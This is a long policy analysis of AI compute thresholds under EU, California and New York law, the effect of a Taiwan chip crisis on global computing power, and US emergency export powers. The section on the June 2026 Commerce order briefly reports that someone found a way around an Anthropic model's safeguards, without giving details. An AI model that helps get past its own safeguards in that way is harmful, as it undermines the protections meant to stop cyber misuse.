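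These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials will start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

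California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer above it must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. They normally have to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally.

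The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but gives developers less time to report incidents. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
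| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than an idle cluster of 100,000 H100s costs its owner in half a day. California's fines also apply only to developers above the revenue limit.

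*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal standard. A federal law could also override SB 53. Congress is therefore a more direct threat to the two state thresholds than a chip shortage.

### How developers count training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For many language models, the first method is:

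training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

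The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This leaves some doubt near the threshold, since a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used just over 10^25.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission, recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on model size and training data and the other on chip time, so that officials can compare them. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 to make this comparison. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported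 about 2.8 million hours of chip time. The two figures agree if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is plausible. If DeepSeek had reported half as many hours, the chips would have had to run at about two-thirds of peak speed, and officials would have had good reason to ask questions.

### What happens with half the chips

An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 50,000 take about 58.

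| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |

A shortage can take a model below a threshold if its developer doesn't extend the training run to compensate. In 90 days, 100,000 chips can do 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A quarter as many chips can do 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, which is below the American thresholds but well above the European one of 10^25. The developer would have to lose about 97% of its chips before a 90-day run fell below the European threshold.

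Losses on that scale are unlikely for the largest companies, even if factories stopped. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has only about 0.6% of the computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest runs may also be far above the thresholds. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030.

Slower training helps regulators a little. If a developer gives notice just before training starts, officials have 58 days to prepare their tests instead of 29. But a company short of chips might keep its best model for its own researchers because it cannot serve millions of customers. The EU's definition excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use, so they would matter more in a shortage.

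### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better data, model designs and training methods. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. That would be far below the American thresholds and close to the European one.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from an analysis of "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. With a range this wide, a compute threshold could stay useful for years or become outdated in months.

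| Yearly fall in computation needed | A 10^26 FLOP model after one year | After two years | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Normally, growth in computing power partly hides this problem. Erben and colleagues find that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The leading models therefore move further above a fixed threshold, and more of the models behind them cross it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covers so many older designs that they recommend raising it to 10^26, so officials can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

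A long shortage would weaken the case for raising the compute threshold. Fewer new models would cross it, while models below it would keep improving. Erben and colleagues also suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run stopped growing for two years and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a developer just below that threshold could almost match the leading model from the start of the shortage. The threshold would still identify the leading models, but it would no longer cover every model with a given dangerous ability.

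The Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without rewriting the AI Act. California is slower because its legislature has to adopt any changes. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. New York's first report with suggested changes is not due until 2028.

### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

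DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to invention. It trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export rules. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the communication software to work around the slow connections. V3 was one of the best openly available models of its time, and training it took about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold.

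Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the existing trend in costs would have predicted. The computation figures mostly support him. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before V3, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times as much as V3 used. With a threefold yearly improvement, an equally good model would have needed about one-seventh as much computation after 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true rate was probably faster than threefold, but it was far below 60-fold.

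DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. Finding better algorithms takes many such experiments, which also need chips, so a shortage could slow the search for efficiency even as it makes each discovery more valuable. Companies with plenty of chips also have a strong reason to look for efficiency. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to use its efficiency gains to build larger models.

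DeepSeek's success alone cannot show whether a chip shortage speeds up progress, because nobody knows what the company would have built with unlimited H100s. The shortage of good chips probably influenced which problems its engineers worked on, but there is much less evidence that it made progress faster overall. Regulators should therefore not assume that a shortage will push improvement to the top of Barnett's range. Even at the bottom of that range, an unchanged threshold would become much less useful within two or three years.

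### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after almost every step, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the changes. Barnett cites work on these methods by leading AI companies and a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A model of that size would have to train on about 23 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

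Splitting training across sites does not reduce a developer's legal duties, since ten sites that each contribute 10^25 FLOP to one model have together done 10^26. It does make the developer less likely to be caught, because ten modest clusters attract less attention than one enormous one. Distributed training would also be more tempting in a shortage, when a developer might have to combine whatever chips it could rent.

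Barnett considers a stricter system in which governments ban training above a threshold and monitor every large cluster. To stop developers from using many small clusters instead, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The traffic check might not work against a skilled opponent. Lowering the size at which monitoring begins would cover more small clusters but make the system more intrusive.

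### Computation that the thresholds leave out

Many recent models give better answers when they reason for longer, so a developer can partly make up for less training by using more computation each time the model runs. None of the three thresholds counts this extra computation. A chip shortage would limit it somewhat, since longer reasoning for millions of customers takes a lot of hardware, but would do little to stop someone from using one powerful model for a few dangerous tasks. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may need only a few to run.

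Distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". The student can pick up much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer does not have to count the computation used to train the teacher.

The developer must count the compute used to generate training data that is not public, but this is usually small. If a teacher model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token generates 1 trillion tokens, it does about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the EU threshold. This matters most when the student and teacher belong to different companies, because if a developer distils its own model, the Commission may treat the result as a later version of the same model, with the original duties still in force.

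An earlier bill in the New York State Senate would have closed this gap by covering any model distilled from a frontier model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the version the governor first signed covered distilled models whose computation cost more than $5 million. The final law has no clause covering distilled models.

Distillation also makes it harder to judge how efficient Chinese developers are. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, some of V3's apparent efficiency came from computation that OpenAI had paid for. A shortage would make distillation more attractive everywhere, because buying answers from a strong model takes far fewer chips than training one.

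### Why honest reporting matters more than borders

A smuggled H100 adds as much to a model's training compute as a legal one, so regulators can apply a threshold without knowing how the chips reached the data centre. Training abroad does little to help a developer avoid the rules, because the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and New York's to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state. But a developer that stays out of all these places can ignore the thresholds, so they cannot replace export controls on China.

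Thresholds do rely on developers to report their own figures, which Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check:

- Cloud companies could identify large customers and estimate how much computation they use.
- Regulators could keep a list of large clusters and their owners.
- They could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported computation.
- Employees could report false figures, with legal protection from retaliation.

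Most of these checks could continue when inspectors cannot travel. Cloud records would still exist if the companies' systems were running, and an employee could contact a regulator from anywhere. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report violations. However, Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand data from cloud companies.

Looking for models that perform too well for their reported computation would be less reliable in a shortage. A developer that lied about its computation would look much like one that had found a better algorithm or distilled a stronger model. Officials would have to examine more innocent companies to find a dishonest one, and they may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing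 and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What defence exemptions remove

All three laws have exceptions that can cover military AI. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York's law covers only nongovernmental developers, so a federal agency could train a model of any size without reporting it.

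These exemptions could matter more during a war even if no government suspended its rules. If the Pentagon paid a company to train a 10^27 FLOP model and the contract forbade any disclosure, California probably could not make the company publish a report about it. The military might also get scarce chips first, so a larger share of the biggest training runs could be exempt. If the company later sold a version to the public, the ordinary duties would apply to that version.

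### Thresholds, capability tests and company size

The main advantage of a compute threshold is still that it can be applied before training. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect measure of ability but the most suitable one at present. Erben and colleagues see a threshold as a way to decide which models deserve closer examination, and it does not have to identify every dangerous one.

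Rules based on capability are closer to what governments care about than compute thresholds are. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon works equally well on a distilled model, an efficient one and one that reasons for hours. But by the time there is a model to test, the developer could already have copied it or someone could have stolen it. Testing also takes specialists, who may be scarce during a crisis.

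The EU combines the two approaches. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced. This makes the European threshold better suited to a long shortage than the American ones, if officials have enough staff to find the risky models below it.

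Company size is easier to check than computation, because accountants already audit revenue. New York's final law replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A revenue test does not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it can miss a new company with rich investors and few customers, which may be just as able to train a dangerous model.

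New York also dropped a test based on cost. Before the amendment, the law generally covered a model only if its computation cost more than $100 million and exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 69 million hours of H100 time at 40% of peak speed, which would cost $83 million at $1.20 an hour and $139 million at $2. A shortage that raised rental prices could have brought more models under the law, and a glut could have exempted them again. A FLOP threshold doesn't change with chip prices, so developers can plan around it even when the market is unstable.

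## How much computing power would a Taiwan crisis remove, and who would hold the rest?

TSMC's factories kept running through the chip shortages and the Iran war. If a crisis stopped Taiwan's chip exports, the world would have about 40% of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had after one year, and about 16% after two. The United States would still hold roughly 70% of what remained. China could keep making some chips, but its share would rise only from about 10% to 12% in two years unless it got many more memory chips.

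China has practised for a possible blockade in recent military exercises, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Researchers have also studied a full invasion and a milder option in which China inspects ships and aircraft.

### A customs quarantine

In a customs quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect traffic to and from Taiwan and would stop some ships and aircraft. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks China might use its coast guard and maritime militia to do this close to the island, with warships nearby, to make it look like law enforcement.

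*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) imagines how a Taiwan crisis might affect TSMC, beginning with live-fire exercises around the island in May 2027. China requires aircraft to land on the mainland and ships to stop for inspection before continuing. It promises chip companies that their supplies are safe, but insurers warn shippers away and most air cargo services stop flying. By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state-backed buyers then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises safe passage if the sale goes through.

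Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely. They also doubt that China could run TSMC well, because employees might refuse to work or quietly sabotage machines, and foreign suppliers could withhold software and materials. But their scenario shows how chip exports could fall even if the factories were left alone.

The loss of computing power would depend largely on whether China let fuel reach Taiwan. Singleton and Montgomery, in a report described by Fox News, warn that an "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks. The government might then have to choose between supplying electricity to hospitals and to chipmakers. If China let fuel through and only inspected other cargo, many chips might still arrive, though late.

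Bloomberg Economics' scenarios suggest that a quarantine of Taiwan could cost almost anywhere from 0.2% to 5.3% of world output in the first year, or about $220 billion to $5.9 trillion. It does not estimate the cost of a quarantine separately. The low figure is for a "heightened tensions" scenario, which includes Chinese attempts to control nearby waters and which Bloomberg considers the most likely of the five it modelled. The high figure is for a full blockade, and Bloomberg treats customs inspections as a mild form of blockade.

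### A blockade

In a full blockade, China would try to stop nearly all traffic. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy and reportedly has less than two months of coal and gas for its power stations, according to *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

*Lights Out?*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, reports on 26 war games that CSIS ran to test a blockade of Taiwan. CSIS found that the island's electricity production might fall to 20% of normal, according to a Defense News story reposted in Isegoria's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity* (2025). At that level, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking. A US airlift could bring in supplies but would not meet all of Taiwan's needs, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

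Bloomberg Economics assumes a year-long blockade, though it expects a real one to end much sooner. Chip inventories would run out within weeks. If Taiwan's factories had stood idle for lack of materials, restarting exports could take months after the blockade ended. Over the full year, output would fall by 12.5% in Taiwan, 8.9% in China and 3.2% in the United States.

The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the global cost of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. This is less than half of Bloomberg Economics' figure. Both estimates may oversimplify by treating a blockade and a war as separate events. CSIS concluded that a blockade was likely to escalate into a larger conflict in almost every scenario, Taiwan News reported.

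### An invasion

Bloomberg Economics expects an invasion to start with heavy missile strikes. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industry, so some damage to chip factories might be unavoidable. Cyberattacks could also cut power to undamaged factories, and engineers might not come to work. If the United States joined the war, fighting over sea lanes would also disrupt ports in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia.

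Bloomberg Economics considers a few months of fighting plausible, though its model again uses a year. Bloomberg assumes that all trade between the United States and China stops, that US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods, and that Taiwan loses 40% of its output. It also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the American or Chinese homeland. In the model, world output falls by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, close to the Institute for Economics and Peace's estimate of $10 trillion.

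| | Customs quarantine | Blockade | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Could halve within weeks if China stops fuel | Could fall to 20% of normal | Strikes and cyberattacks could cut it off |
| Materials and shipping | Delays, with many insurers and shippers staying away | Almost nothing gets through | Almost nothing gets through, and nearby countries lose port capacity |
| Chip factories | Undamaged, but perhaps short of power | Probably undamaged but idle | Some damage likely |
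| Duration | Weeks or months | Up to a year, probably less | A few months, then years of rebuilding if factories are lost |
| World economic loss in the first year | No direct estimate | $2.7 trillion to $5.9 trillion | $10 trillion to $10.6 trillion |

### Why AI would lose more than other industries

Bloomberg Economics calculates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's supply of cutting-edge processors and other logic chips, and 31% of older ones. It assumes that industries using these chips would cut output to match. In a war, China would also stop exporting its chips, and shortages of materials would spread. Outside China, output would then fall by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips.

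The loss of new AI chips would be closer to 100%, because almost all AI chips made outside China depend on TSMC. The 62% figure covers all cutting-edge logic capacity, including some that Intel and Samsung use for their own products.

Stockpiles could reduce the economic damage, but Bloomberg Economics' model also leaves out likely causes of further harm, such as a Chinese ban on exporting critical minerals and magnets. It may underestimate how far share prices would fall if investors lost confidence in AI. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15% of world output.

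### What factories elsewhere could make

TSMC opened an advanced factory in Arizona in late 2024 and soon began making 4-nanometre processors there, including some for Nvidia. But *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) noted that these processors still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. If that remained true in a blockade, the Arizona factory could keep running but could not supply finished AI chips.

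TSMC is spending about $250 billion on 10 American plants, according to *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026). President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half the world's chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* says the American plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference soon enough, partly because of labour and water shortages. Replacing TSMC would not be enough, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

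Samsung is the nearest substitute for TSMC, but it is much smaller and could not make chips designed for TSMC without changes to the designs. Intel could help more with PCs, since it already supplies over 70% of their processors. Neither company could quickly take over production of Nvidia's chips.

South Korea could still make high-bandwidth memory in a blockade, but most of it could not be used without Taiwanese packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung could switch some production back to ordinary memory, which would help phone and PC makers. In a war, they might also have trouble shipping memory.

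If a war destroyed much of TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, fully replacing it would probably take longer than the usual two to four years for a new factory, because every chipmaker would want machines from ASML and a few other suppliers at once.

### How far behind the world would fall

Suppose the installed base of chips doubles every 10 months and then supply stops. If supply had continued, the world would have 2^(12/10), or 2.3, times as many chips after a year, so the stoppage leaves it with about 44% of the computing power it would have had. After two years, that share falls to 19%.

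Recent growth has been faster. New capacity doubles about every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year, and the installed base will grow at the same rate if that continues steadily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

Chips also break down. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody can replace them, and the stock would otherwise have grown *g*-fold a year, the world has ((1 − *f*)/*g*)^*t* of its expected computing power after *t* years. The last two columns below use an assumed failure rate of 5% a year.

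| Normal yearly growth | After 1 year, no failures | After 2 years, no failures | After 1 year, 5% fail each year | After 2 years, 5% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 48% | 23% |
| 2.3-fold (doubling every 10 months) | 44% | 19% | 41% | 17% |
| 2.5-fold (doubling every 9 months) | 40% | 16% | 38% | 14% |
| 3-fold (as in 2025) | 33% | 11% | 32% | 10% |

Most of the shortfall comes from chips that are never made. If computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and production stopped, the world would have 40% of its expected computing power after a year. If 10% of existing chips also failed during that year, the figure would fall only to 36%. If other factories instead kept supplying a tenth of the pre-crisis flow, it would rise only to 44%.

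If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month halt in chip production would leave the world with 80% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a six-month halt would leave it with 63%. If a war destroyed the factories and nothing replaced them for three years, the figure would be about 6%. Once production resumed at its old level and growth rate, the world would stay behind by the length of the halt. These figures overstate the loss if growth would have slowed anyway for lack of electricity or money.

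### Who holds the existing chips

About 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 is located in the United States, 10% in China and 18% in other countries. The 71% held by five large American companies is based on ownership rather than location, so a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts towards both that figure and the 18% in other countries.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. In a long halt to chip supply, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would therefore have great influence over which developers could grow. Google and Meta also use a lot of computing power to choose which ads and posts to show users, and could move some of it to training models. A leading AI company could keep expanding for a while even if the world's total computing power stopped growing.

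China's share is harder to measure, because Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but they could lose access to those immediately in a war. Their large sites at home are smaller than the biggest American ones. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

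### What China could keep making

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 chips will have the computing power of about 23 million H100s.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newest processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls. Its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei could make up for the lower density with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. It appears to have made the pieces in its latest chip smaller for this reason.

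High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign-made stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce it. Huawei has therefore designed one version of its newest chip to use slower memory.

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Probable source of memory | Could production continue without foreign memory? |
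|---|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | Yes |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Yes |
| 430,000 Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory | No |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | No |

The 990,000 chips with Chinese memory each have about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal about 500,000 H100s. Huawei could probably sustain this much in a crisis if its factories had everything else they needed. Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba and Cambricon, would add some chips but would also compete for CXMT's memory.

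A war could disrupt Chinese factories too, since chipmakers everywhere rely on foreign machines and chemicals. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that it would be hard to stop Chinese production without bombing the factories. That argument is plausible for a short war, but worn parts and chemical shortages would matter more in a long one.

China's position should improve with time, so a crisis in 2030 could favour it much more than one in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 if Chinese memory production grows very quickly.

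The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This looks like an exaggeration, because by Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would equal 88 million H100s, almost four times what Nvidia will make this year. But nobody expects Huawei to grow that fast, so the Council's broader conclusion that Huawei cannot catch up soon still holds.

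### How the shares would change

As an illustration, suppose the world has chips with the computing power of 50 million H100s when the crisis begins, 2.5 times the total at the end of 2025. At current shares, the equivalent of 36 million would be in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million elsewhere. Assume also that nobody outside China gets new chips and that no existing chips fail.

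| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| When supply stops | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| After 2 years, if China adds 0.5 million a year | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| After 5 years, if China adds 0.5 million a year | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| After 2 years, if China adds 2.5 million a year | 65% | 18% | 16% |
| After 5 years, if China adds 2.5 million a year | 58% | 28% | 14% |

The higher rate would require far more memory than China makes now, and more processors from SMIC. China might get some of that memory from South Korea, whose memory makers would be looking for new customers after losing most of their AI business. Existing chips could matter as much as new production. The 600,000 H200s reportedly sitting in Hong Kong have more computing power than Huawei could add in a year at the lower rate.

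A halt in Taiwan's chip supply would mainly stop the American lead over China from growing. When the crisis begins, the United States has about 7 times as much computing power as China. After another year of normal growth, it would have about 16 times as much if China relied only on its own production. After a year without supply from Taiwan, it would have about 6.5 times as much. The gap between these two outcomes would be smaller in practice, because China would also import and smuggle some chips in a normal year.

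### Does dependence on Taiwan make war more or less likely?

People often call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because both China and the United States would suffer if a war destroyed it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that export controls have weakened the shield. China has less to lose if it already cannot buy TSMC's best chips, and stopping production could slow American AI. They think the temptation to attack might be strongest before TSMC's American plants can work without Taiwan. They still expect politics to matter most in China's decision, and note that Chinese leaders may not believe that AI will be decisive.

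*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwanese chips first. This fits Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument, but Huawei's output suggests that China is still far from replacing what TSMC makes.

The Council on Foreign Relations replies that China wanted Taiwan long before modern AI existed, and that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign factories, including TSMC, to make advanced chips. Such a ban would make little sense if the government were planning a war to capture TSMC. However, it does not rule out a war to cut off America's chip supply, and it would leave China with less to lose from one.

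Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the suppliers behind TSMC deter an invasion more than TSMC itself does. China could capture TSMC's factories but not run them for long without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. Their study of trade and conflict found that irreplaceable goods deter war more than a large volume of trade does. This is a strong argument against invading to take over the factories, but a government that only wanted to stop production would not need those suppliers.

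Losing Taiwan's chip production would also badly hurt China's economy. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, Chinese output falls by 11% and American output by 6.6%. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American one. Chinese companies cannot buy the best AI processors, but Chinese factories use enormous numbers of ordinary chips in phones, cars and machinery, so China still has some economic reason not to attack Taiwan.

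Goldstein is more worried about what the United States would do, because TSMC's investment in Arizona could give Washington an economic reason to fight for Taiwan. Some people in Taiwan fear the reverse, that the United States will care less about the island once it can make its own chips. The Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* describes TSMC as well aware of the government's concern about losing the shield. If Chinese leaders expected the United States to fight, they might be less likely to attack, but any war would be larger.

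A war would be a very expensive way for China to catch up in AI. In the illustration, two years without Taiwanese chips raises China's share of the world's computing power by only two percentage points at the lower production rate. The war would benefit China more by keeping the American lead from growing. How much that tempts Chinese leaders depends on whether they think the next few years of AI development will be decisive.

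## Would governments keep the controls in a war over Taiwan?

In a war over Taiwan, the US government would almost certainly keep its ban on sending advanced AI chips to China and make it stricter. Allies could be less sure of getting chips, because their orders would compete with the American military's. AI developers would probably get waivers from some safety duties. The president already has the legal power to do much of this within days. In June 2026, with no such war under way, one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off two AI models worldwide.

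### Emergency powers over chips

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950 for the Korean War (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*). Presidents have since used it during the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

The Defense Production Act's simplest power is the priority order. If the Pentagon placed one for AI servers, an American manufacturer would have to fill it before any commercial order and pass the priority on to its American suppliers. BIS, which licenses chip exports, also runs this system for industrial goods, so it would help decide who gets chips at home.

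The president can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War but have barely used it since (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, a few such orders could give the military first claim on it.

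| Tool | What a president could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | Move military orders for chips or cloud computing ahead of all others | Does not bind factories in Taiwan |
| DPA allocation | Divide chips or computing time among users | Courts have rarely tested it |
| "Is informed" letter | Make one company get an export licence, starting immediately | Covers only what the law counts as an export |
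| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreign countries or people after declaring an emergency | Exempts informational materials |
| Trading with the Enemy Act | Ban trade with an enemy | New measures need a declared war |

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. A stopgap law of September 2026 extended it only to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During that lapse, which spanned the fighting in the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used other laws to give military orders priority. A lapse in a Taiwan crisis would therefore be a nuisance but would not leave the president powerless.

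BIS can act even faster by confidentially telling a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without public comment. BIS used one in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia another in 2025.

### How Commerce removed two models in June 2026

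On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, and the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

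A company that both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later it lifted the remaining controls. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

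*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while models with similar abilities remained available. In a war, Commerce could send the same letter to every leading American developer, but it could not withdraw models whose weights people had already downloaded.

The order's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Users also never receive the model's weights when they send a prompt, and BIS had previously said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. A company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

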